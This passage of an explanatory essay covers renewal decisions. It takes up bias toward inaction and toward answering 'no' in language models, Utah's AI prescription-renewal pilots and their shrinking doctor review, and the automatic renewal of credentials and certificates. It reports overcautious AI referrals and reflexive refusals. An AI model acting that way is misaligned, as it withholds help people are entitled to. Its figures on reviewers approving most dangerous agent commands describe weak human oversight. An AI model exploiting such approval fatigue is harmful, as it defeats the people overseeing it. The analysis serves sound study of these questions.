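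Her answer must be about which setting is better. If she means only that she would never get around to changing it, omission bias has affected the second step, where leaving things alone is the answer that counts against the status quo. The tests are also limited because Bostrom and Ord apply them to consequences and leave other moral considerations aside. An assistant might be more useful with two years of mail, but it would still need her permission to read it.

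Neither test helps much in deciding whether to renew at all. That choice has only two options, so it isn't much of a coincidence if the current one is better.

### Would I grant this today?

"Would I grant this today, on these facts?" is a plainer and more useful question for the yes-or-no part. In the equation above, the answer depends on $N$, the appeal of the option with nothing in place, instead of $S$. The manager wouldn't buy a design program today for a team with no designer, so she should cancel this one.

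Asking whether one would approve something today if it were new can mislead when stopping is more disruptive or risky than never starting. A doctor might give a new patient a different drug today and still be right to leave an existing patient on one that has suited her for years. A doctor who would not start her on that drug today should ask whether the better one is worth the trouble and risk of changing.

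The answer's reliability also depends on what "these facts" include. An assistant that looks only at the payment record, which doesn't show that the designer has left, will answer yes. Sometimes the missing facts favor renewal. The IT department may have approved the mailbox access after a security check that nobody wrote down, and a fresh decision that ignores the old approval would lose whatever that check found.

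People also find it hard to answer as if the permission didn't exist. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students accepted that the group had shown a bias but doubted that they would fall for it themselves. Trying to be fair may therefore not be enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser wondered whether retirement savers would be less attached to their current split if their annual statement compared several splits without marking theirs. An assistant could easily do the same by showing the manager three mailbox limits and "no access", with what each would allow, and telling her which one she has only after she has chosen. That would be silly for the tablets, because the doctor needs to know the current dose.

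### Are language models biased in the same way?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested language models for omission bias in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

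In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The effect is clearest in the questions about helping others, where people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

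The models also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite choice. Cheung and colleagues first tested this with 474 more people, then with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In those dilemmas, the wording moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, tested a partly different set of models and found no such tendency in GPT-4o.

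In renewal decisions, a model's bias toward answering "no" and its bias toward inaction can reinforce or offset each other. Answering "no" to "Should I renew the mailbox access?" or "Should I cancel the design program?" requires no action, so a model with both biases would let the mailbox access lapse and the design program continue. The biases conflict when the question is "Should I let the mailbox access lapse?", because "no" now means renewing it. An assistant could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same mailbox depending on how the question is worded.

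The last part of the study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for a cause. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original, which had only been trained to predict text, didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. So tuning in general doesn't seem to produce the biases, but something in chatbot tuning probably does. Maier attributes them to companies rewarding what they and their users consider good chatbot behavior. That is plausible, but a comparison within one family of models can't show which part of the tuning is responsible, or whether other companies' methods have the same effect.

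### Newer tests

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of scenarios. In the first version of one pair, a friend waits for your word before putting down a badly injured deer. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" both times, neither giving the word nor stopping the friend, leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers are inconsistent about whether the deer should die. Lee and colleagues count only these double refusals as omission bias.

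Of the eight models tested, Gemma-3-12B showed omission bias in 55% of the pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. But Gemini answered "yes" to both versions in another 23% of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent. Larger models showed the bias less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes pushed them toward acting in both versions.

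These rates come from deliberately hard cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which AI personas with different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate was 30% in this selected set, compared with about 17% in a random sample from the wider pool. Most renewals are more routine than any of these dilemmas, so their rate could be even lower.

Not all models lean toward inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. The answer was yes in 41.5% of GPT-4o's responses and 99.2% of o1-mini's. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and separates a preference for the word "no" from other influences such as the order of the answers.

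Other 2026 tests combine status quo bias and omission bias, which favour opposite choices in a prescription renewal. *CogBias* (2026) puts them in one category, though it notes that Ritov and Baron had separated them. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) includes "treating inaction as the default" in its definition of status quo bias. A high score on either test would predict that an agent keeps paying for the design program, but not whether it renews the prescription for the tablets.

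Lee and colleagues' method could separate the two biases. Their example is nearly a renewal. A model with omission bias may advise letting surgery go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advise against arranging the same surgery if it isn't. The mailbox case could have two versions, one in which access ends at midnight unless the assistant extends it, and one in which access continues unless the assistant ends it. With the same facts in both, an unbiased assistant should reach the same outcome. An assistant with omission bias would let the access end in the first version and continue in the second, and one with status quo bias would keep it in both. Keeping it in both could also be a sound judgment, so the test needs some cases in which the access is clearly no longer useful.

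Results from written dilemmas may not carry over to such a test if the agent has real tools. The models in these studies were giving advice, but an assistant told to "keep my prescriptions up to date" has a task, and pressing the button finishes it. The inclination to finish the task could easily outweigh a mild preference for inaction.

The wording around the button may also matter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes experiments with two games in which one option was already filled in. Models were less likely to follow the default when it was worded as a permission and more likely when it was worded as an instruction. The wording had a larger effect than the choice of model. The same assistant could therefore make different decisions about the manager's $40 depending on whether the payment page reads "you may keep your plan" or "keep your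 plan".

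## Should an AI renew a prescription more readily than write one?

Of the manager's four requests, only the one for blood pressure tablets could make her ill if it were wrongly granted or wrongly refused. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions like hers. In October, the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne. Utah made doctors check fewer of Nolla's cases than Doctronic's, though it should have made them check more if renewing were always the safer decision.

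### What a renewal should check

A refill left on the label needs no new decision, but a renewal does. In a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, says a prescriber may have to consider, among other things, new symptoms, lab results, other illnesses, drug interactions, side effects, whether the patient takes the drug as directed, and whether the goals of treatment have changed. The manager's doctor would want to know whether the tablets still control her blood pressure, whether they now lower it too far, and whether she has started taking anything that interferes with them. The doctor can't learn this from the original prescription, because it depends on what has happened since.

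Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the licensing board, often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," Smith says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

With some drugs, the passage of time is enough reason to stop. A doctor may prescribe a short course of the steroid prednisone to calm a flare-up, with the dose falling to zero over a week or two. Renewing that prescription can be wrong even if the original was right and the patient has had no side effects. Continuing a drug past the period for which it made sense is usually called *legacy prescribing*. It can begin without a dramatic change in the patient, so neither the patient nor the doctor may notice.

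Physicians also use prescription expiry dates to bring patients in and check on other health problems, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Even if an AI made the right decision about every drug, some patients could miss a visit at which a doctor would have found another problem.

### How people renew prescriptions now

Doctors often check much less than the college's list suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is in charge of the pilot, writes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that in ordinary primary care, a clinician covering for colleagues frequently works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at each patient's recent lab results and other changes. The office concedes that there is little precise national data on how thorough these reviews are.

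Doctronic makes the same observation in its proposal to the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It adds that a routine renewal is "a lower risk patient encounter" and could therefore receive less regulatory scrutiny. But doctors' habit of renewing without looking shows only that they treat renewals as low-risk. They approve good and bad requests in the queue almost alike, so their approvals are little evidence that the habit is safe.

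The habit of renewing prescriptions without asking about side effects is a better argument for reconsidering what we compare the AI with. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may well do better than a clinician who asks none, even if it does worse than a doctor who has the chart open and the patient in the room.

Pharmacists also continue some drugs without a prescriber. Most US states let them dispense an emergency refill of a long-term medicine when they have tried and failed to reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth, or the quantity last dispensed, of a non-controlled drug that the patient currently takes and that the pharmacy has on file. If the manager lived there, her pharmacist might be able to keep her from running out on Saturday, and the decision about whether the tablets were still right could wait for an appointment.

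Running out of medicine harms patients. The office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year, and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs, to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Those numbers cover every reason for missing doses, including forgetting, side effects and doubts about the drug, and easier renewal helps with few of these. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription filled, but even that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals could therefore prevent some unknown fraction of the 125,000 deaths, though even a small fraction would matter.

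### How Doctronic's pilot works

Suppose the manager lives in Utah and her assistant sends her to Doctronic's website. She opens a free account and verifies her identity through an outside service. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name to hers and reads the drug and dose. It queries Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.

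The chatbot then takes a medical history under eight headings:

1. the exact drug, dose and way of taking it
2. the condition it is for
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. changes in her health, and whether she has had the lab tests she should have had
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can renew the tablets for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must refer complicated or worrying cases to a physician. The manager and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI, can also ask for a physician at any time. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement also limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, in person or by video. The attached list has 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood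 pressure, diabetes and depression.

That is more than many patients get from the queue, but two of the checks are weaker than they look for someone like the manager. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so she can't tell whether the tablets are working without a reading, and the agreement doesn't explicitly require the AI to ask for one. The Surescripts query is weak because the network dates a prescription from its latest approval. The AI would see hers as six months old, although her doctor last examined her two years ago.

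Its own renewals could make this worse. Under the agreement, Utah will not discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. Someone who later reads the pharmacy record may therefore see a recent prescription under a doctor's name even though no doctor examined the case.

Doctors' supervision of the AI decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Under the signed agreement, sampling starts only in this third phase, though Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample in the second. The office's director can amend the plan in writing.

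The pilot's own authority expires unless it is extended. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months, and must do so at least 30 days before the agreement ends. The office can also cancel the agreement at any time.

### The first five months

In the first five months, while doctors still reviewed every case, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one doctor was satisfied in 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI was right to refer 69% of the cases it sent to a physician and overly cautious in the other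 31%.

Out of 100 requests, the first doctors' opinions come out roughly like this:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wants more first |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI sends the case to a physician | 9 | 19 |

The AI recommended renewal for about 88% of the requests the first doctor would have renewed and about 25% of those the doctor wasn't ready to renew. Dividing 88% by 25% gives the AI's approval a strength of about 3.5 as evidence, compared with 9.5 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. If the second doctor's opinion settles the disagreements, the strength rises to about 9.

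The higher number is too generous, because a second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first objected to it. If second doctors had also objected to 9% of the renewals that the first doctors accepted, both doctors would have agreed with the AI on only about 83% of its recommended renewals.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the manager had forgotten to mention a hospital stay and the chatbot's questions hadn't brought it out, the reviewing doctor would have approved the renewal for the same mistaken reason as the AI, and their shared mistake would have counted as agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

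The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the AI draws ordinary medical conclusions from the facts it has, but much weaker evidence that it has the right facts.

Doctronic's evidence from before the launch was even less relevant. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company's data showed its AI matching doctors' prescribing in more than 99% of cases. The proposal gives a nearly identical figure, 99.2%, for treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits. Those patients had new complaints, so the study tested something closer to a first prescription than a renewal. The lower agreement in the pilot could mean that renewals are harder than they seem, or just that reviewers are more demanding when they must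 sign off on a prescription.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later.

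Utah could have set a stricter standard for Doctronic, as it did in a similar pilot with Legion, which uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Legion's pilot has the same sequence of 250 and then 1,000 cases, and doctors must agree with its AI more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's contract requires it to measure how often doctors agree with its AI but sets no minimum. Its rates of 91% and 97% are both below Legion's minimums, though the two companies may not count agreement in quite the same way.

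### How cautious should the AI be?

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called some of its referrals overcautious. Oskowitz is right that false alarms can harm patients, since someone who gives up halfway through the process may stop taking a useful drug.

But in this pilot, a false alarm does much less harm than an outright refusal would. When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, the patient got a video appointment with a human, according to the state data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). If the appointment comes before the tablets run out, an unnecessary referral wastes some of the doctor's and the patient's time, whereas an unnecessary renewal of a blood thinner can cause a hemorrhage. In the earlier formula, the appointment lowers $b$, the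 harm from blocking a renewal that was fine, so the AI should need to be surer before it renews. The state seems to agree, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Any tuning also has to account for both kinds of disagreement between the AI and doctors. Per 100 requests, the AI made about 9 referrals that doctors thought needless and recommended 6 renewals that the first doctor wouldn't yet have made. Making the AI more lenient could remove some of the 9 but would probably add to the 6. Asking better questions could reduce both.

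### The doctors' objections

Members of the Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot from the news. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They worried mainly that an AI would renew drugs without the necessary clinical oversight. Smith gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient may not know she has an early ulcer, and the pharmacy record would show only that she had collected her tablets on time.

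The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They added that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This was a fair reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later ones, when a physician's approval comes only after the patient has the drug or, for most patients, not at all. The American College of Physicians, focusing on that transition, argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and it wanted evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. It also warned of *automation bias*, the tendency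 to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A doctor who sees "renewal recommended" above a tidy summary may approve a case they would otherwise have questioned. If so, even the first phase's reviews are less independent than the state suggests, and its results are too favorable.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI in medicine, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have something to lose if machines take over renewals, but Smith could still be right about stomach ulcers. Doctronic also has an economic interest in the outcome, at least as large as the doctors'.

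The college's strongest demand was for independent evidence. In March, the Stanford summary had criticized the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since commissioned one, and in October it announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). An evaluation that only repeated the comparison between the AI and doctors, using the AI's own notes, would not answer the main question. Evaluators could check the AI's renewals against patients' full medical records and count how often the records contained a reason to stop the medication.

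### What a pharmacy record leaves out

The May memorandum takes up exactly this gap. Critics had asked why Doctronic could renew drugs without seeing the patient's electronic health record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded much of their point. It calls a health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record". The fill record shows which drugs a patient collected and when. It doesn't show:

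- lab results, such as the kidney tests that matter for the diabetes drug metformin
- blood pressure and heart rate over time
- new diagnoses or a pregnancy that the patient may not mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant
- a bad reaction after a single dose
- a doctor's worries about whether the patient really takes the drug
- a hospital's decision to stop or replace the drug

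The last of these is the most troubling for a renewal. A hospital can tell a patient to stop taking a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. The AI would then renew a prescription that another doctor had already stopped. It might find this out by asking the patient, but only if the patient understood and remembered the instruction.

The office's defense is that people also renew prescriptions with limited information. It cites clinicians working through a queue, pharmacists giving emergency refills, and emergency rooms, urgent-care clinics and telehealth companies, which often prescribe without a full history. Requiring the health record would hold the AI to a standard that several of them don't meet.

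The office then weakens its own defense by noting that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember her, while an AI that exchanges typed messages can do neither. Emergency treatment is also usually short, whereas Doctronic renews drugs for chronic disease, where changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood matter most. The comparison therefore shows that the AI isn't uniquely ill-informed, but not that any of these channels is good enough for repeated renewals. If the queue misses hospital instructions, processing renewals faster will cause more of them to be missed.

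The office considered three options. The strictest would let the AI renew a prescription only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free video appointment, on the first or second visit to the site. The middle option would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and record the reason if the patient declined both. The third was to change nothing. The office chose the middle option, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider and a strict rule might keep them from getting their drugs.

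That figure overstates the burden, because people without a provider could take the free appointment. The strict rule would exclude only those who wouldn't or couldn't take it, and some of them are the patients whose last real review was longest ago. The middle option still has some merit, since a patient who refuses the appointment may otherwise stop taking the drug. A single 30-day renewal, with the appointment required before the next one, would have addressed that concern.

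The office also argued that health records matter less here because Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes metformin, whose safety depends on the kidney tests the office itself mentions, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust using blood tests. It also includes several drugs usually taken only briefly, such as a cough-and-cold combination and the painkiller ketorolac, which doctors normally limit to five days when taken by mouth. Renewing ketorolac for a second month would be far more worrying than starting it.

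### Different drugs, different reviews

In the last part of the memorandum, the office proposes separate rules for drugs on the list that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

| Drug | Before renewing | When a physician must see the patient or review the case |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (against blood clots) | Ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs, and recent or planned procedures; have current lab results on file | First supply lasts 30 days; visit at about day 90; review twice a year after that |
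| Long-term prednisone (steroid) | Evaluate blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function | Visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Short steroid courses | The AI may never renew them | Each course needs its own active prescription |
| Chlorthalidone (for blood pressure) | Have a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first renewal | Visit at day 90, with blood pressure and electrolytes checked |
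| Flecainide (for heart rhythm) | Remove it from the list | Not applicable |

For the clot drugs, a single "yes" to the screening questions would send the case to a physician. By July, Utah had removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

These rules fix much of the problem with counting from the latest approval, because another successful 30-day renewal would not postpone the day-90 visit. They also separate questions a patient can answer, such as whether she has a nosebleed that won't stop, from those that need a test, such as what her potassium level is.

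Whether the manager's tablets would get this treatment depends on which drug she takes. If she takes chlorthalidone, the AI would need a blood panel and she would have to see a physician by day 90. If she takes amlodipine, another blood pressure drug on the list, the memorandum adds no schedule, and only the pilot's general limits would apply. Some difference makes sense because chlorthalidone can upset the body's salts. But patients on either drug need their blood pressure checked now and then, so the general limits should at least require that.

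### A new prescription for acne

Nolla's pilot started on October 5, 2026. Patients pay $4.99, give a medical history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI analyzes the skin and recommends a treatment. It handles only mild to moderate acne and passes severe or complicated cases to a human doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). It can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and anything else goes to Nolla's clinicians, according to the company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

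| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewals | First prescriptions |
| Drugs | 192 in the original list, for many conditions | Acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Doctor reviews before sending | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Until about the 500th or 600th patient |
| After that | 5% to 10% a month | A sample |
| Main evidence | Patient's answers, pill bottle, pharmacy record | Patient's answers, photographs |
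| Follow-up | A clinician visit after a limited number of renewals | Weekly check-ins |

KSL reports Fadul as saying that Nolla's second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, while Sunil describes it as the first 500 prescriptions. Either way, doctors stop checking every case after about half as many patients as in Doctronic's pilot.

The state's choice is reasonable, even though Doctronic's AI has an earlier doctor's decision to work from and Nolla's has none. An acne cream that doesn't suit a patient will most often irritate the skin or fail to help. The AI can see most of what it needs in the photographs, and a patient whose face turns red and peels can report it at the next weekly check-in. New prescriptions carry some risks of their own, such as an unknown allergy or a pregnancy, during which doctors avoid certain acne drugs. Patients can usually answer questions about these at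 the start of treatment.

Apixaban is the opposite case. The patient may have taken it safely for a year, but failing kidneys can raise its level in her blood without her feeling anything, and the first sign may be a serious bleed. A year without problems is decent evidence that she tolerates the drug, but little evidence about whether she developed a kidney problem last month.

The number of reviewed cases also matters more with a drug like that. Suppose an AI's decisions seriously harm one patient in every 1,000. The chance that no one is seriously harmed is 78% among the first 250 patients, 55% among the first 600, and 29% among the first 1,250. Nolla's shorter trial is acceptable because a skin cream should cause serious harm much less often than that. Doctronic's longer trial is arguably still too short for 192 drugs, because many of them will come up in only a few cases.

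The state also changed its approach after its first agreement, with Doctronic. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the May memorandum proposed deleting this clause. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company's terms from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. According to KSL, members of the licensing board helped plan the pilot this time.

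### Is "renewed" a good measure of risk?

It is reasonable for an AI to renew a prescription more readily than write one when the drug and the patient stay the same. For example, an AI might get requests for amlodipine from two patients, one who has taken it for a year with good blood pressure readings and one who has never tried it. The renewal is the easier decision because the first patient has shown that she tolerates the drug and that it works for her. She also has more to lose from an interruption.

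Even then, the advantage depends on the readings. Without them, the AI knows only that she has been collecting the tablets and hasn't complained, which is weak evidence that they are working when the condition has no symptoms. Renewal has no advantage for drugs meant to be taken for a limited time, such as a steroid taper, because if the first course worked, that is a reason not to have a second.

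The distinction between new prescriptions and renewals is a very poor guide to risk across different drugs. Going by it alone, renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, would seem safe and writing a first prescription for an acne cream would seem risky. A regulator would do better to ask how badly the drug can hurt someone, whether the AI can observe the facts that matter, and how soon anyone would notice a mistake. Acne treatments do well on all three, while blood thinners do badly whether the prescription is new or a renewal.

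Utah may be moving toward rules that don't depend on whether a prescription is called new or a renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill, published by the state on November 24, 2026, that classifies medical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A *directive* system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An *integrated autonomous* system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

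By that definition, a doctor who approves forty renewals in a batch without opening the charts would have trouble claiming to have reviewed any of them. Doctronic's second phase looks directive, and its third looks autonomous for the 90% or more of renewals that no doctor will see. Once doctors check only a sample of Nolla's new prescriptions, the rest would look autonomous too.

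## When should permissions and credentials be renewed automatically?

The manager's doctor might renew her prescription a few times a year, while her mail service renews the assistant's login about once an hour without anyone reviewing it. Automatic renewal is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for a decision that the assistant should still have access.

### What a token refresh checks

Access tokens usually last minutes or hours, so a thief who copies one can't use it for long. The assistant exchanges its refresh token for a new access token without the manager noticing. Each time, the mail service checks that the refresh token is genuine, that it belongs to this program and that nobody has revoked the access.

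If each access token lasts an hour, the assistant uses about 4,400 new tokens in six months, all based on consent given with one click in April. The service would issue the same tokens whether the manager found the assistant indispensable or had forgotten it existed, and even if the assistant's own software had changed completely since April.

Access tokens should still refresh automatically. If the manager had to approve each hourly refresh, she would probably click through most of the 4,400 prompts without reading them, and the assistant often works while she is asleep. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, points out that long tasks can outlast their access tokens and so need a secure way to refresh them. But the consent needs its own end date, like the ten days in Watson's example. The manager's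 consent ends at midnight tonight.

### What a certificate renewal checks

The case for automatic renewal is clearer for web certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of a web address. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular code on the site. Software can handle the request, the check and the installation without human involvement.

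The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules, is shortening the life of certificates in steps from 398 days to 47 (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). DigiCert, a certificate issuer, lists the date of each step.

| Certificates issued | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

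A shorter life doesn't by itself mean that anyone checks the domain more often, because an issuer may reuse an earlier check. The limit on reuse is also 200 days at present, according to CA/Browser Forum (2026), and it will fall to 10 days by March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). Suppose an issuer checks a domain today. It can issue another certificate 200 days from now without checking again, and that certificate can last another 200 days. A browser may therefore rely on a check that is up to 400 days old. In general,

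$$\text{oldest possible check} = \text{reuse period} + \text{certificate life}.$$

Under the old limits, a website's TLS certificate could remain valid for up to 796 days after the last check that the site controlled its domain. From 2029, the maximum will be 57 days. A site that renews once a month will then have to prove control of its domain every time, so each renewal will be a real review of that one fact.

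Renewing an ordinary certificate doesn't involve checking whether the site is honest, whether its software is secure or whether it still does what it did last year. A fraudster who registers a lookalike of a bank's address controls that address, so they will pass every time. Some certificates also name the company behind the site, but the 2025 ballot reduces how long evidence of the company's identity can be reused only from 825 days to 398.

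A CA/Browser Forum ballot proposed in July 2026 would rely on control even more. For certificates with "extended validation", the kind with the most identity checks, it would drop a repeat check that the domain still has the same registered owner. The stated reason is that the check is redundant because issuers already verify control again. That's reasonable for a certificate, which ties a site to whoever controls the address now. It would be a bad rule for the mailbox, because if the manager left and a successor took over her account, the successor would control the mailbox without having agreed to let an assistant read it.

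Certificates suit automatic renewal because the issuer, rather than the site requesting the certificate, can retest nearly everything an ordinary certificate certifies, with little effort. Mailbox access is different because it depends mainly on whether the manager still wants to allow it, and the only reliable way to find out is to ask her.

Short credential lifetimes also limit the damage when revocation fails. If an agent has passed part of its authority to other agents, they should lose it when the first agent does, but South calls ensuring this a "largely unsolved" problem. South suggests limiting a credential by number of operations as well as by time, because a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. A limit of 200 messages would cap what the assistant could do with a permission the manager had forgotten, although it wouldn't remind her that the permission existed.

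### Unused apps and access reviews

Android, Google's phone software, withdraws an app's access to sensitive data such as location and contacts if the owner hasn't used the app for a few months. The app can request access again when the owner next opens it. Letting access lapse is a sensible default here because the owner can reverse a mistake with about one tap. That tap is $b$ in the earlier formula, the loss from refusing an appropriate authorization. Because $b$ is so small, an unused permission should continue only if it is very likely to still be appropriate.

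The rule misses permissions that are in use but harmful. A weather app that someone opens every day can keep recording their location.

A rule that revokes unused permissions needs changing before it will work for agents, because an agent can use a permission without anyone benefiting. If an assistant sorts a manager's inbox every hour, its access will never count as unused, even if she has gone back to reading her mail in the order it arrived. A better measure would be when she last opened one of the folders it sorts mail into. Revoking a permission that is still needed also does more harm when an agent works unattended, because nobody may be there to tap "allow" when a job fails at 3 a.m. Warning the user a week beforehand would solve most of that problem.

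Companies use periodic *access reviews*. Every few months, a manager or system owner gets a list of the people and programs with access to a system and marks each one "keep" or "remove". A review can catch access that is used daily but no longer appropriate, such as when an employee has moved from sales to finance but still browses the customer database. Access lapses by default only if the company removes the entries that nobody marks. Otherwise, it continues until someone marks it "remove".

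A reviewer with an hour to check 300 entries has 12 seconds for each, and might understandably approve them all. If they wrongly remove a colleague's access, the colleague will soon complain, but if they wrongly keep it, probably nobody will notice.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test that used commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that people caught only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

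If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, their approval has a strength of 0.97 divided by 0.86, or about 1.1, compared with 9.5 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. After 50 prompts the strength is about 1.02, so an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different groups of people, but the true rates would have to be very different for these approvals to be useful.

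Anthropic used the comparison to argue for automated review, which caught 89% of the same commands. How well automated review works also depends on how many safe commands it blocks.

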